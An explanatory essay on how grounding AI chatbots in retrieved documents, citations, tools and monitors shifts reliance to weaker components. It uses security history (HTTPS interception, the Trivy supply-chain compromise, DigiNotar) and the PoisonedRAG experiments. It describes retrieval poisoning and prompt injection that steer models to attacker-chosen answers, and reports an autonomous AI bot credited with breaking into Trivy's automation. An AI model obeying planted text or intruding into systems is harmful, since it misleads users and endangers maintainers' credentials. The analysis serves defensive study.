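# When grounding an AI system moves trust to a weaker point of failure

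## What grounding is, and how it changes what a user relies on

Grounding means tying an AI model's output to something outside the model: documents, citations, the results of software tools, a checker or a monitor. Developers do this because a language model working alone generates text from patterns fixed during training, and its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact without an attacker's involvement. Grounding reduces hallucinations in many settings, but it also makes the output depend on these outside things and on anyone who can alter them.

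Suppose a bank's customer asks a chatbot for the telephone number of the bank's fraud line, and suppose the chatbot comes in three versions.

The first version answers from its training alone. For the answer to be right, the number must have appeared in the training text often enough for the model to reproduce it exactly, the bank must not have changed it since, and the model must output it instead of another plausible number. The customer relies on the model and on the company that trained it. Outsiders also have some influence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that developers collect training data from many internet sources, which attackers can target. But to change one phone number that way, an attacker has to act before training, and the change may not survive it.

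The second version fetches pages about the bank and answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the usual parts of a RAG system: a knowledge store, a retriever and a generator. The retriever converts the question and the documents into embeddings (long lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning) and returns the passages most similar to the question. The generator is the language model, which answers with those passages in its input.

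*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same path into six stages, and a fault at any of them can keep the user from getting the right phone number. First, a source has to contain the right number. Software then has to copy that page into an index and cut it into passages without separating the number from the bank's name. Retrieval has to rank the right passage above an old directory entry or the page of a bank with a similar name. The fourth stage adds the chosen passages to the model's prompt, the fifth generates an answer from them, and the sixth delivers it. This design lets the bank update the number the chatbot gives by editing one page, without retraining the model. Xu and colleagues also credit retrieval with better factual accuracy, easier adaptation to specialist fields, and answers that a reader can trace to their evidence.

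The third version adds a citation, which links to the page given as the source of the number. The citation doesn't change what must be true for the answer to be right, but it gives the customer a chance to catch a wrong one. That chance depends on the customer opening the link, the page containing the number, and the page belonging to the bank. If the page doesn't support the statement, the chatbot has made an unsupported claim, even if the number is correct. A customer who is reassured by the link and dials a wrong number without checking the page shows overreliance, which means accepting an output that one should have rejected or checked.

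### The vocabulary of reliance and attack

A relied-on component is a part of the system whose failure makes the result wrong or unsafe, with nothing else to prevent it. Security engineers usually call such a part "trusted" because its failure can break the system's security. They reserve "trustworthy" for a part that won't fail, so a trusted part can easily be untrustworthy. A trust shift occurs when a safety measure changes which component is relied on. The move from the first chatbot to the second is a trust shift because the customer used to depend mostly on the model's parameters and now depends mostly on a web page and the path to it.

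Retrieval and citations are two of the four common kinds of grounding. The third is tool results, where the model calls software, such as a calculator, a database or the bank's own directory, and bases its answer on what comes back. The fourth is external checkers and monitors. A checker tests a finished output, for example by verifying each step of a mathematical proof. A monitor watches a system's inputs, outputs or reasoning and flags or blocks problems. Either one adds more when it is an independent check, meaning that it does not tend to make errors on the same cases as the system it checks. For example, a second chatbot trained on the same old web pages may well confirm the same disconnected phone number.

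A system's attack surface is all the places where an outsider can feed it input or alter it. Retrieval enlarges that surface. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says retrieval reduces some hallucinations but also describes it as "a new pathway by which untrusted data becomes model context". Xu and colleagues stress that an attacker can use this pathway without touching the model or the user's question.

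The two attacks that matter most are poisoning and prompt injection. Poisoning is planting false or manipulative material where a system will later retrieve it or learn from it. (NIST uses the word only for attacks on training, but researchers who study retrieval also use it for planted documents.) Prompt injection is text in retrieved material that the model treats as an instruction. A poisoned page about the bank gives a false number, while a page with a prompt injection might tell the chatbot to ignore all other sources. Prompt injection works because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through one channel, and nothing in the format marks which is which. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that an attacker has typed into an ordinary form.

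Retrieval can shift trust a little or a lot, depending on who can write to the store. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, the operator of a fixed company collection knows the sources in advance, and few people have write access. On the open web, almost anyone can publish.

### Random error and chosen error

When a model hallucinates a bank's phone number, the error is accidental, and most wrong numbers either don't connect or reach a stranger. An attacker chooses the bank, the day and the false number. They will target a question that people ask when they are frightened and ready to read out their card details, perhaps in the week after news of a data theft, and give a number that they answer themselves.

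An average error rate can hide this, as an invented example shows. Customers of a thousand banks ask a chatbot for their bank's fraud line, and each bank's customers ask equally often. Working from memory, the chatbot gives the wrong number for fifty banks, an error rate of 5 percent. With retrieval, it is wrong only for one bank, for which a fraudster has planted a page, so the error rate falls fiftyfold to 0.1 percent. A tester who checks a hundred banks at random has a 90 percent chance of missing that bank, yet every customer of that bank who asks for the fraud line reaches the fraudster. Whether customers are better off overall depends on how much worse it is to reach a fraudster than to reach nobody.

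Older literature on computer security also distinguishes accidents from attacks. *Schneider on Security* observes that attacks follow incentives, while no similar incentive drives other causes of failure, such as earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray particles striking a chip. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham write that ordinary engineering prepares for Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by bad luck. They call a network under an opponent's control Satan's computer, because its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Their evidence was security protocols of two to five messages that experts had published and studied. A serious flaw in one went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another for seventeen.

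Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, quantifies the difference between random errors and errors chosen by an adversary. Suppose a line flips 30 percent of the bits it carries. If the flips are random, a good code can still deliver about 0.12 bits of message per bit sent. This rate is 1 − H(p), where p is the share of bits flipped and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If an adversary chooses which 30 percent to flip, the rate at which a code can guarantee correct delivery is zero, as it is for every p above one quarter.

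Grounded systems still make random errors. A retrieved page may be out of date or contain a mistyped digit. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) applies this distinction to all material that deserves less than full trust, which may be honest but wrong, or may be hostile. He also points out that a model that ignores its sources and answers from memory can score well on a test of resistance to attack, though its answers are right only by accident. A developer therefore can't escape the problem by going back to the first chatbot.

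### Where an attacker will push

Attackers look for the easiest way in, so a system in which every part must hold is only as strong as its weakest part. Anderson and Needham drew on surveys of failures in banking systems and utility meters that support this weakest-link idea. In the great majority of cases, attackers had exploited blunders of design and management rather than breaking the encryption, as people expect a clever opponent to do. One prepaid electricity meter accepted tokens bought in a shop. The designers protected the amount of money recorded on the token but forgot to protect the tariff code, so a forger could set the price to a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour and keep a meter running almost for ever.

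Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes the asymmetry as one of knowledge, since the defender is uncertain about the whole system while the attacker has to resolve uncertainty about only one path. He adds that anyone who can influence an AI agent's inputs, for instance through a document it retrieves, can steer how the agent interprets its task.

Attack research on retrieval has concentrated on the new component, the collection, as the weakest-link idea would predict. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues gathered, 42 start by planting material in the collection before any retrieval takes place, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers put their main control at that stage. This suggests that researchers have paid more attention to attacking the collection than to protecting it. These counts of papers don't establish how often real attackers poison collections,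 since researchers may favour poisoning because it is easy to set up in a laboratory.

The image of a chain fits parts that must all work, like the six stages of retrieval. It does not fit a part that can stop another part's failure, such as a checker whose only effect is to reject wrong answers. Much of the disagreement about grounding is over whether a given measure adds a point of failure or a safeguard. One measure can do both. A citation is a safeguard for a reader who opens the link, but it adds a point of failure for a reader who merely feels reassured by it.

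### Szabo's security holes and what can be said against them

In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) makes the general argument that an added safeguard can itself be the weakness. A trusted third party is an outside organisation that users of a security protocol must rely on. Szabo defines a security hole as any weakness that raises the risk of violating the parties' goals, such as privacy or the safety of their property. A designer who assumes a trusted third party puts such a weakness into the design, because the assumption does not make the third party honest or competent. Someone then has to fix the weakness by other means, typically expensive traditional ones such as vetting staff, auditing them and drawing up legal protections.

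Szabo's main example was one he had helped to build, the certificate authority, a company that issues certificates vouching that an encryption key belongs to the person or website named. The code for web encryption cost users a few dollars, while Verisign, the most popular authority, could charge several hundred for a certificate. Szabo judged Verisign's procedure for checking identities to be far more exposed than the encryption it supported.

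Szabo recommended that designers list every third party they are assuming, state what each is and is not expected to do, and assign a cost and a risk to each. He also took up a suggestion from Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". This works well for chatbots, because saying that a customer "trusts" a retrieved page makes a risk sound like a benefit, and "is vulnerable to" makes the risk explicit. Szabo acknowledged that the replacement is wrong where trust is well informed, as with body armour that has passed thorough testing.

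He thought it was sometimes right to leave a small security gap open. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, left the first exchange of keys open to interception. Web encryption closed the same gap with certificate authorities, at what he estimated was a cost of billions of dollars. He knew of no case in which anyone had used the SSH gap to read a user's traffic. One practitioner's knowledge is weak evidence that no such attack happened, but he was right that going without a safeguard can be better when the threat is rare and the safeguard creates its own risks.

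Every system has to rely on something. Szabo concedes that "all security protocols have security holes", so finding a hole in a new design is not enough to reject it. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) made a related point about the blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that its inventor had presented as doing without trust. Schneier argued that it moves some trust from people and institutions to cryptography, software and networks, which are often single points of failure with no recourse when they fail. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment, but someone who forgets the login credentials for a bitcoin wallet loses everything in it. He told readers to ask how people could abuse trust in the new system, and whether that is better or worse than the abuses possible in the old one.

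That question is more useful than Szabo's slogan because it can be answered either way. Szabo's essay is still the better guide to keeping track of risks and benefits, because a designer who follows it must count the new component as a liability before claiming the benefit.

### What a strong component would look like

Some components are fit to be relied on for a system's entire security. The classic account of what that requires is James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which is nearly thirty years older than Szabo's essay. (This is a different Anderson from Needham's co-author.) In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson reported for the panel that studied the problem. The report found that existing controls were there "to contain accidents or errors", because their designers had never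 considered a user who meant harm.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three conditions. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, or an attacker could change it. The system must invoke it every time, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. And it must be small enough that analysis and testing are sure to be complete, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

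He then applied the conditions to a real product, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but users' programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran outside that check. That broke the second condition. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions broke the third. Several teams of testers had already broken into the system, so it wasn't safe from tampering either.

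Anderson wrote that even when the testers in such tests fail to break in, the security of the system remains unknown. The same caution applies to the standard measure in AI security, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked cases in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. A low rate shows only that those particular attackers rarely succeeded.

Most grounding falls well short of Anderson's three conditions. The open web is not tamper-proof, a citation provides a check only when a reader opens it, and a monitor that is itself a large language model is far too big to analyze completely. Shkolnikov finds that a common shortcut, instructing the model to disregard suspicious text, meets none of the conditions, because later text can make the model stop complying. But the conditions describe a mechanism that must stop a determined attacker unaided, and grounding can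 be useful without doing that. A web page that is right most of the time can still remove many hallucinations.

### Four questions for every case

Put together, these arguments suggest asking the same things of any grounding measure:

1. What did the user rely on before?
2. What does the user rely on after?
3. How costly is each to corrupt?
4. What happened to measured errors, both the random ones and the chosen ones?

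A bank fraud that Anderson and Needham describe shows how a change to a system can move trust to a weaker point, although the bank was adding a convenience and not a safety measure. One of Britain's largest banks wanted customers to be able to withdraw limited sums at night, while its mainframes were busy with other processing. It encrypted each customer's PIN, wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip, and gave the cash machines a copy of the key so that they could check PINs themselves. These withdrawals then depended on a magnetic strip that the customer carried instead of on the bank's central computers.

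A thief could corrupt the strip with a card-encoding machine, whereas corrupting the central computers would have taken an insider or a serious break-in. Nothing on the card tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief could write a stranger's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and empty the stranger's account without breaking the encryption. A thief who did this taught the trick to others. The record is poor on the fourth question. Anderson and Needham mention at least two criminal trials, bad publicity, and the bank's switch to checking every withdrawal online, but they give no figures for the losses or for the number of honest customers who got their cash at night.

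## Three security measures that opened a new way in

Security measures can move trust to a weaker point, just as the British bank's night-time withdrawals did. Antivirus programs decrypt web traffic to look for malware, scanners search software for known flaws, and certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. Each guards against real attacks but also gives users something new to rely on, and researchers or attackers found a way in through all three.

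### Scanning encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts web traffic with a protocol called TLS to stop anyone between a browser and a website from reading or changing it. This also keeps a company's malware scanner from reading the traffic. *mdTLS* (2023) points out that attackers exploit this by hiding malware in encrypted traffic. Many antivirus programs and corporate proxies (machines that relay a company's web traffic) therefore decrypt the traffic, scan it and encrypt it again.

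TLS should make that impossible. The products get round it with an extra root certificate:

1. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the browser accepts only if the signatures on it lead back to a root certificate in the root store, a list of approved authorities.
2. The antivirus installer, or the company's IT department, adds the product's own root certificate to that list. From then on the browser accepts any certificate that the product signs, for any website.
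3. When the user opens her bank's website, the product intercepts the connection, makes a certificate for the bank's domain on the spot and signs it.
4. The browser checks the signature, finds the product's root certificate in the store and shows no warning. It encrypts the user's data to the product.
5. The product decrypts the data, scans it and sends it on over a second TLS connection, which it has opened to the real bank.

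This requires no attack on the cryptography. Bursztein (2017) explains in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* that browsers are working as intended, since only an administrator or a program with access to the computer's files can add a root certificate.

Before the product is installed, the browser's TLS code protects the user's connection all the way to the bank. Afterwards, it protects only the connection to the product, and the user relies on the product's code for the rest. If the product accepts a forged certificate from someone posing as the bank, the browser can't detect the forgery, because it receives only the valid certificate that the product made.

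In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) examined 7.75 billion TLS handshakes, the exchanges that open a connection, to find out how often products intercept connections and how well they do it. In the first message of a handshake, the connecting software lists the encryption methods and features it supports, and each browser has a characteristic list. If a connection claims to come from Firefox but offers a feature that Firefox has never had, some other program must have made it.

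The researchers collected handshakes in 2015 and 2016 at Mozilla's update servers for Firefox, at several popular shopping sites, and at Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of other sites. They graded the security of each intercepted connection from A, as secure as a current browser's, to F, where an attacker between the product and the website could intercept and decrypt it. They then compared each grade with the one the user's browser would have received alone.

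| Where | Share intercepted | Less secure (paper's introduction) | Less secure (paper's results) | Graded F after interception | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare (US) | 10.9% | 54% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the connections that became less secure: 97, 32 and 54 percent in the introduction, and 65.7, 26.5 and 45.3 percent in the results section. The lower set is better supported because it matches the paper's breakdown of how connections moved between grades. Bursztein, a co-author, also uses 65 percent for Firefox and 45 percent for Cloudflare in his summary. In both sets, interception reduced security far more often than it improved it.

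The interception rates are uncertain, even though they are reported with decimals. The first count at Cloudflare was 31 percent. Durumeric and colleagues suspected that bots giving a false browser name had inflated it, so they restricted the sample to large American networks that mainly serve ordinary users. At Firefox, nearly half of the intercepted clients had the fingerprint of a software library on Android phones, and the researchers couldn't tell which app was responsible. The data from the shopping sites gives the clearest picture of who was intercepting. Of the intercepted connections there that the researchers traced to a product, 58 percent came from antivirus software, 35 percent from corporate proxies and only 1 percent from malware.

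Some users of older browsers became more secure. Between the measurements at the shopping sites in 2015 and those at Cloudflare in 2016, Chrome and Firefox dropped RC4, an encryption method that standards bodies had begun to advise against. Old versions of Internet Explorer and Safari still offered it, so a product that replaced their handshake with a better one improved their security. This accounts for much of the difference between the two sets of measurements, in which security improved for 4.1 percent at the shopping sites and 14 percent at Cloudflare. A person who can't update an old browser may be better off with a well-maintained proxy.

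Well-kept proxies were rare, though. Durumeric and colleagues also tested products directly, with default settings. Eleven of twelve corporate products weakened connections, five severely, and so did 18 of 20 products for personal computers, ten severely. Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway didn't check websites' certificates at all. Behind such a product, an attacker on the route to the bank can use a certificate he made himself instead of one from a recognised authority. The few products with good grades copied the browser's own list of encryption methods, which suggests that careless engineering caused much of the weakening. But even those products skipped some of browsers' extra checks.

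Later measurements suggest that the practice persisted. In *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, Fisher and Valenta found in March 2019 that 11.3 percent of requests to Cloudflare looked intercepted, against 10.9 percent in the earlier study. The figure was 18.6 percent when they counted only requests with a recognisable browser name. *Investigating hidden root certificates in the wild* (2022), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a study that measured from the user's side. Over five months, volunteers' browsers received certificates from locally added roots in 0.54 percent of web connections, affecting about five million clients. More than half of those clients had roots whose names imitate real authorities, such as a "Certum Trusted NetWork CA 2" that differs from the genuine one by a capital W. Some of these may come from malware, which can use the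 root store as antivirus software does.

The products improved only partly. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) examined thirteen corporate products and found four that did not check certificates by default. Three others shipped with a ready-made signing key, so anyone could install such a product, extract its key and impersonate any website to the product's other customers. *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone, 2024) reports 2022 tests of four products, three of which accepted revoked certificates. The exception was ESET's antivirus program, but in December 2023 ESET had to fix a flaw that could make browsers trust certificates signed with obsolete algorithms (Paganini, 2023, *ESET fixed a high-severity bug in the Secure Traffic Scanning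 Feature*).

All these studies measured openings for attack. They didn't count how many attackers used them, or how much malware the scanning stopped.

### A vulnerability scanner with access to secrets

In March 2026, attackers did use the new component, Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it in a build pipeline, a series of automatic steps that assemble, test and publish a program whenever its code changes. To publish anything, a pipeline must hold credentials, such as a token for uploading packages or keys to cloud accounts. A scanner that runs as one of the steps is on the same machine and can often reach those credentials. It needs to read the code but doesn't need the publishing token, so a developer can run it in a separate job without secrets, where a corrupted scanner could steal much less.

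The attackers first gained access in late February. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), they exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub, which hosts its code, and took a privileged access token. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) attributes this step to an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw.

On March 1 the Trivy team disclosed the break-in and replaced its credentials, but it missed some and didn't cancel the rest all at once. According to the public vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the changeover took a few days. During that time, an attacker could have used one old token that still worked to read the new credentials.

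On March 19, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers replaced code that Trivy's users were running. Developers usually add Trivy to a GitHub pipeline through a package called trivy-action and choose a version by its tag. A tag is a label that points to one saved state of the code, called a commit, and anyone with sufficient access can move it to another commit. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags, and all 7 tags of a companion package called setup-trivy, to their own commits. They also released a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. A pipeline that had used one of the moved tags for years now fetched the attackers' code, although its owner had changed nothing.

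The altered script in trivy-action was 204 lines long. The first half collected credentials, encrypted them and sent them away. On GitHub's machines, it used administrator rights to read secrets from the memory of the program running the pipeline. The second half ran the genuine scan, so developers saw the results they expected. To make the commits look old, the attackers copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the originals. Close inspection could still reveal the forgery, because commits supposedly from 2021 or 2022 were built on code from March 2026.

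Aqua Security says the attack was contained at about 20:38 that evening, but according to its own list, the altered trivy-action remained a danger until 05:40 the next morning. The attackers returned on March 22, when they published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. According to a message on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026), the known extent of the compromise was still growing.

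On March 24 the attack reached LiteLLM, a library that lets Python programs call many different language models. Integrity360 reports that LiteLLM's developers had scanned their code with Trivy in their build pipeline without pinning it to a specific version, and that the corrupted scanner stole their token for publishing on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the time as 10:39 UTC and estimates that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The developers "believe" that the compromise began with Trivy, and Google's open-source security team states this without qualification in OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages.

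Users who had pinned Trivy to a fixed commit were largely spared. Pinning means specifying exactly which version of a component to run. The reliable way to do this is to give the commit's hash, a long identifier computed from its contents, because a version tag can be moved to different code. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and the old hash still leads to the old code. But pinning a component does not necessarily pin the other components it fetches. According to the advisory copied in GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026), trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by a movable tag until April 2025, so anyone who had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before then got a safe trivy-action that could still fetch a malicious setup-trivy.

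LiteLLM's customers were divided in the same way. People who installed the newest package from PyPI during those 40 minutes got malicious code, but those who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image did not, because its developers had pinned the packages inside it. However, a user who stays on a pinned version also misses security fixes until someone updates it. As a middle course, Aqua's commercial product adopts open-source releases of Trivy after a delay and a review, and the malicious release never got into it.

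The confirmed harm includes the altered releases, the exposure of Aqua's internal code, and the theft of LiteLLM's token, which led to two malicious packages. LiteLLM's developers checked their last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering in the others, according to their *Security townhall updates* (2026). Other projects were also hit. Aqua Security warned that attackers were using stolen publishing tokens to spread malware through npm, the main package index for JavaScript, and Integrity360 reports that they released a self-propagating worm between March 20 and 23. The campaign also affected GitHub packages from Checkmarx, another security company, according to Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The larger published numbers are estimates of exposure. Phoenix Security (2026) estimates that over 10,000 pipelines used Trivy's GitHub packages, but many of them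 may have been pinned to a safe version or may not have run a scan in those hours. Minimus mentions an estimate of at least 1,000 affected company environments. Both companies sell security products, and neither figure is a count of stolen credentials. Aqua told every user whose pipeline might have run the altered code to treat all its secrets as stolen. That was prudent, but it means more people had to act than lost anything, perhaps many more.

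Before a developer adds a security scanner to her pipeline, an attacker who wants the pipeline's secrets has to break into her systems or corrupt a package she uses. Afterwards, he can also attack the scanner's maker, where one stolen token gives him access to thousands of pipelines. A component with that much access should be tamper-proof, which is the first of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. Trivy's users had no way of knowing that their scanner did not meet this condition.

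### DigiNotar and the logs that followed

Certificates depend on outside companies called certificate authorities, which Szabo used as his main example of a trusted third party. A browser comes with about a hundred approved authorities, and in 2011 any of them could issue a valid certificate for any website, so an attacker could target the weakest one. Google's choice of a careful authority did not protect its users from a certificate for google.com issued by a careless one.

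DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority founded in 1998, also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of an investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in there. The intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on June 17, 2011. The servers that issued certificates were in a physically secured room, on a part of the network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. The intruder reached them on July 1 by passing connections through other machines he had taken over, and he issued his first false certificate on July 10.

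To sign anything, a certificate server needed a key held in a separate hardware device, which staff had to activate with smartcards. But logs on some of the servers showed routine lists being signed automatically, which can happen only while a key is active. Staff seem to have left at least some keys active, so the smartcards didn't protect those keys.

DigiNotar noticed 128 false certificates in a routine check on July 19 and revoked them. Fox-IT's *Interim Report* lists another 129 found the next day and 75 more revoked on July 27. The company thought it had contained the break-in and did not tell the public. But it had missed a certificate valid for every address ending in google.com. Attackers had been using that certificate for weeks to impersonate Google when someone posted it on the internet on August 28. Browsers check with the issuing authority whether it has revoked a certificate,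 and DigiNotar's server had logged checks on the false Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since several people can share an address and some old browsers don't check.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues eventually identified 531 false certificates but could not establish that the list was complete. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which were generally kept on those same servers, so a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out further false certificates. Some might have carried the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but the audits had not revealed the weakness. Since nobody could separate the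 genuine certificates from the false ones, software makers rejected them all. The company went bankrupt, according to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*.

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed in the following years, puts the record of certificates where an intruder at the authority can't erase it. An authority submits each certificate to public logs run by other organisations before issuing it. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day. The website presents these promises along with its certificate, and browsers that enforce the system show a warning if the promises are missing. Anyone can read the logs, so Google can search them for certificates in its own name that it never requested.

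The logs would help little if their operators could quietly delete an entry. To prevent that, a log uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that in practice no other data will match. The log hashes its certificates, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value is left. For four certificates a, b, c and d, the final value is:

H( H( H(a), H(b) ), H( H(c), H(d) ) )

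The operator signs this value and publishes it. To prove that c is in the log, he supplies H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. Anyone who has c can then compute the final value and compare it with the signed one. For a log of n certificates, the proof needs about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that the log is append-only, meaning that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order, with new entries only at the end. An operator who removes a certificate can't produce this proof. He could show different versions to different people, but anyone who compared the signed values would have evidence against him. Chrome also requires promises from at least two logs, so a single dishonest operator isn't enough to hide a certificate.

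If browsers had required certificates to be publicly logged in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder could not have used a false google.com certificate without either exposing it to Google within about a day or triggering browser warnings. Instead, seven weeks passed between the first false certificate and the public discovery. The logs would also have given investigators a certificate list that the intruder couldn't edit, which DigiNotar's own servers could not provide.

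Users still need the authorities to check that an applicant controls a domain, because a log records whatever an authority signs. A log also only makes a false certificate detectable, so someone still has to look for it. The logs receive over 450,000 certificates an hour, according to Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis*, a blog post with data from June 2025. Authorities still issue certificates they shouldn't. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* mentions some that an authority issued, without Cloudflare's permission, for the address of a service that Cloudflare runs. The authority has since revoked them, but revocation protects only people whose software checks for it, and three of the products that Berbecaru and colleagues tested did not.

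Traffic scanning can entirely remove the protection that public certificate logs provide. APNIC notes that certificates signed by a locally installed root don't appear in those logs, and browsers accept them anyway. The antivirus program or proxy therefore has to check that the website's real certificate is in a log. None of the products that Durumeric and colleagues tested in 2016 did so, which left their users without this protection against another compromise like DigiNotar's.

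### What the measures had prevented

The benefit of scanning encrypted traffic is plausible but poorly measured. Scanning can catch a malicious download or an employee sending out confidential files, which would otherwise pass through a company's network unseen. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, does not advise against it. Its *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* tells organisations that have assessed the risks and still need inspection to make sure that their product checks certificates properly. Durumeric and colleagues are more critical of antivirus makers, because a program on the user's computer can already read files and the browser's memory and so gains less from intercepting the connection. A proxy at the edge of a network can't see these, so the case for interception is stronger there. But corporate proxies also performed worst, with 58 percent of the proxied connections measured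 at the shopping sites graded F.

Trivy's GitHub package dates from 2021 or earlier, and the attackers' version circulated for about twelve hours. The rest of the time, the scanner warned developers about published flaws that attackers could otherwise have exploited in the finished software. Flaws fixed before release don't produce incident reports, so they are hard to weigh against the credentials stolen in March 2026. A developer who pins the scanner and keeps secrets away from it can get most of the benefit at much lower risk.

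The evidence is better for certificates, and it comes from the attack in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers fed false entries to the servers that translate website names into network addresses, so that people looking for Google reached an impostor site. Without certificates, that would have been enough to collect their passwords. Because browsers required a certificate, someone first had to break into the Dutch company DigiNotar. The intruder needed two weeks to reach its certificate servers and nine more days to get a usable certificate. Once browser makers had removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, updated browsers no longer accepted the certificate.

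## Answering from a document collection and the PoisonedRAG experiments

If outsiders can add documents to the collection a chatbot answers from, a few may be enough to change its answer to a chosen question, even when the collection holds millions. This can take much less effort than the attacks on Trivy, which required a stolen access token, and DigiNotar, where the intruder worked for more than three weeks before he had a usable certificate.

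### How a system picks five documents out of millions

The embeddings that a retriever compares are vectors of several hundred numbers. A small neural network called an encoder computes one for every document in advance. When a question Q arrives, the system goes through three steps:

1. The encoder turns Q into a vector, f(Q).
2. The system gives each document T a score, S(Q, T) = f(Q) · f(T). The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. (Some systems use a separate encoder for questions, or scale all vectors to the same length first.)
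3. The system fetches the k documents with the highest scores, where k is often 5 or 10, and passes them to the language model.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and a customer's question about her bank's fraud line became (0.6, 0.8). The bank's contact page, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A page about mortgages, at (1, 0), scores 0.6, and a recipe, at (0.8, −0.6), scores 0. If the system reads only the best match, it reads the contact page. If an attacker plants a page that scores 0.98, the system reads that page instead, even if the collection also holds ten million recipes.

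The model reads a planted page whenever the page scores higher than the k-th highest-scoring legitimate document. Adding legitimate documents raises that threshold only if they match the question more closely than those already in the top k. The size of a collection therefore gives little protection, which makes the success of five planted texts among millions less surprising.

### What PoisonedRAG showed

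Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran the founding experiments in *PoisonedRAG*, presented at the USENIX Security conference. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer in advance, for example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". He can add five texts to the collection for each question, but he can't read the collection, or see or query the model that writes the answers. He also knows nothing about the retriever in the harder version of the test, while in the easier one he has its parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a retriever that anyone can download.

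A planted text works only if the retriever fetches it for the target question and the model gives the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues showed that neither condition is enough alone. Texts that the retriever always fetched but that asserted nothing false produced the attacker's answer in 3 percent of cases on one set of questions. Texts built only to steer the model did so in 2 percent, because the retriever never fetched them.

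Plain false passages succeeded for 57 to 100 percent of questions, depending on the question set, even when the attacker did nothing to help them get retrieved. The attack doesn't require much skill, because a false passage on the right topic often works.

The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three standard sets. The system read five passages per question. The table gives results for the attacker who knows nothing about the retriever.

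| Question set | Passages in the collection | Correct without an attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% | 92% |

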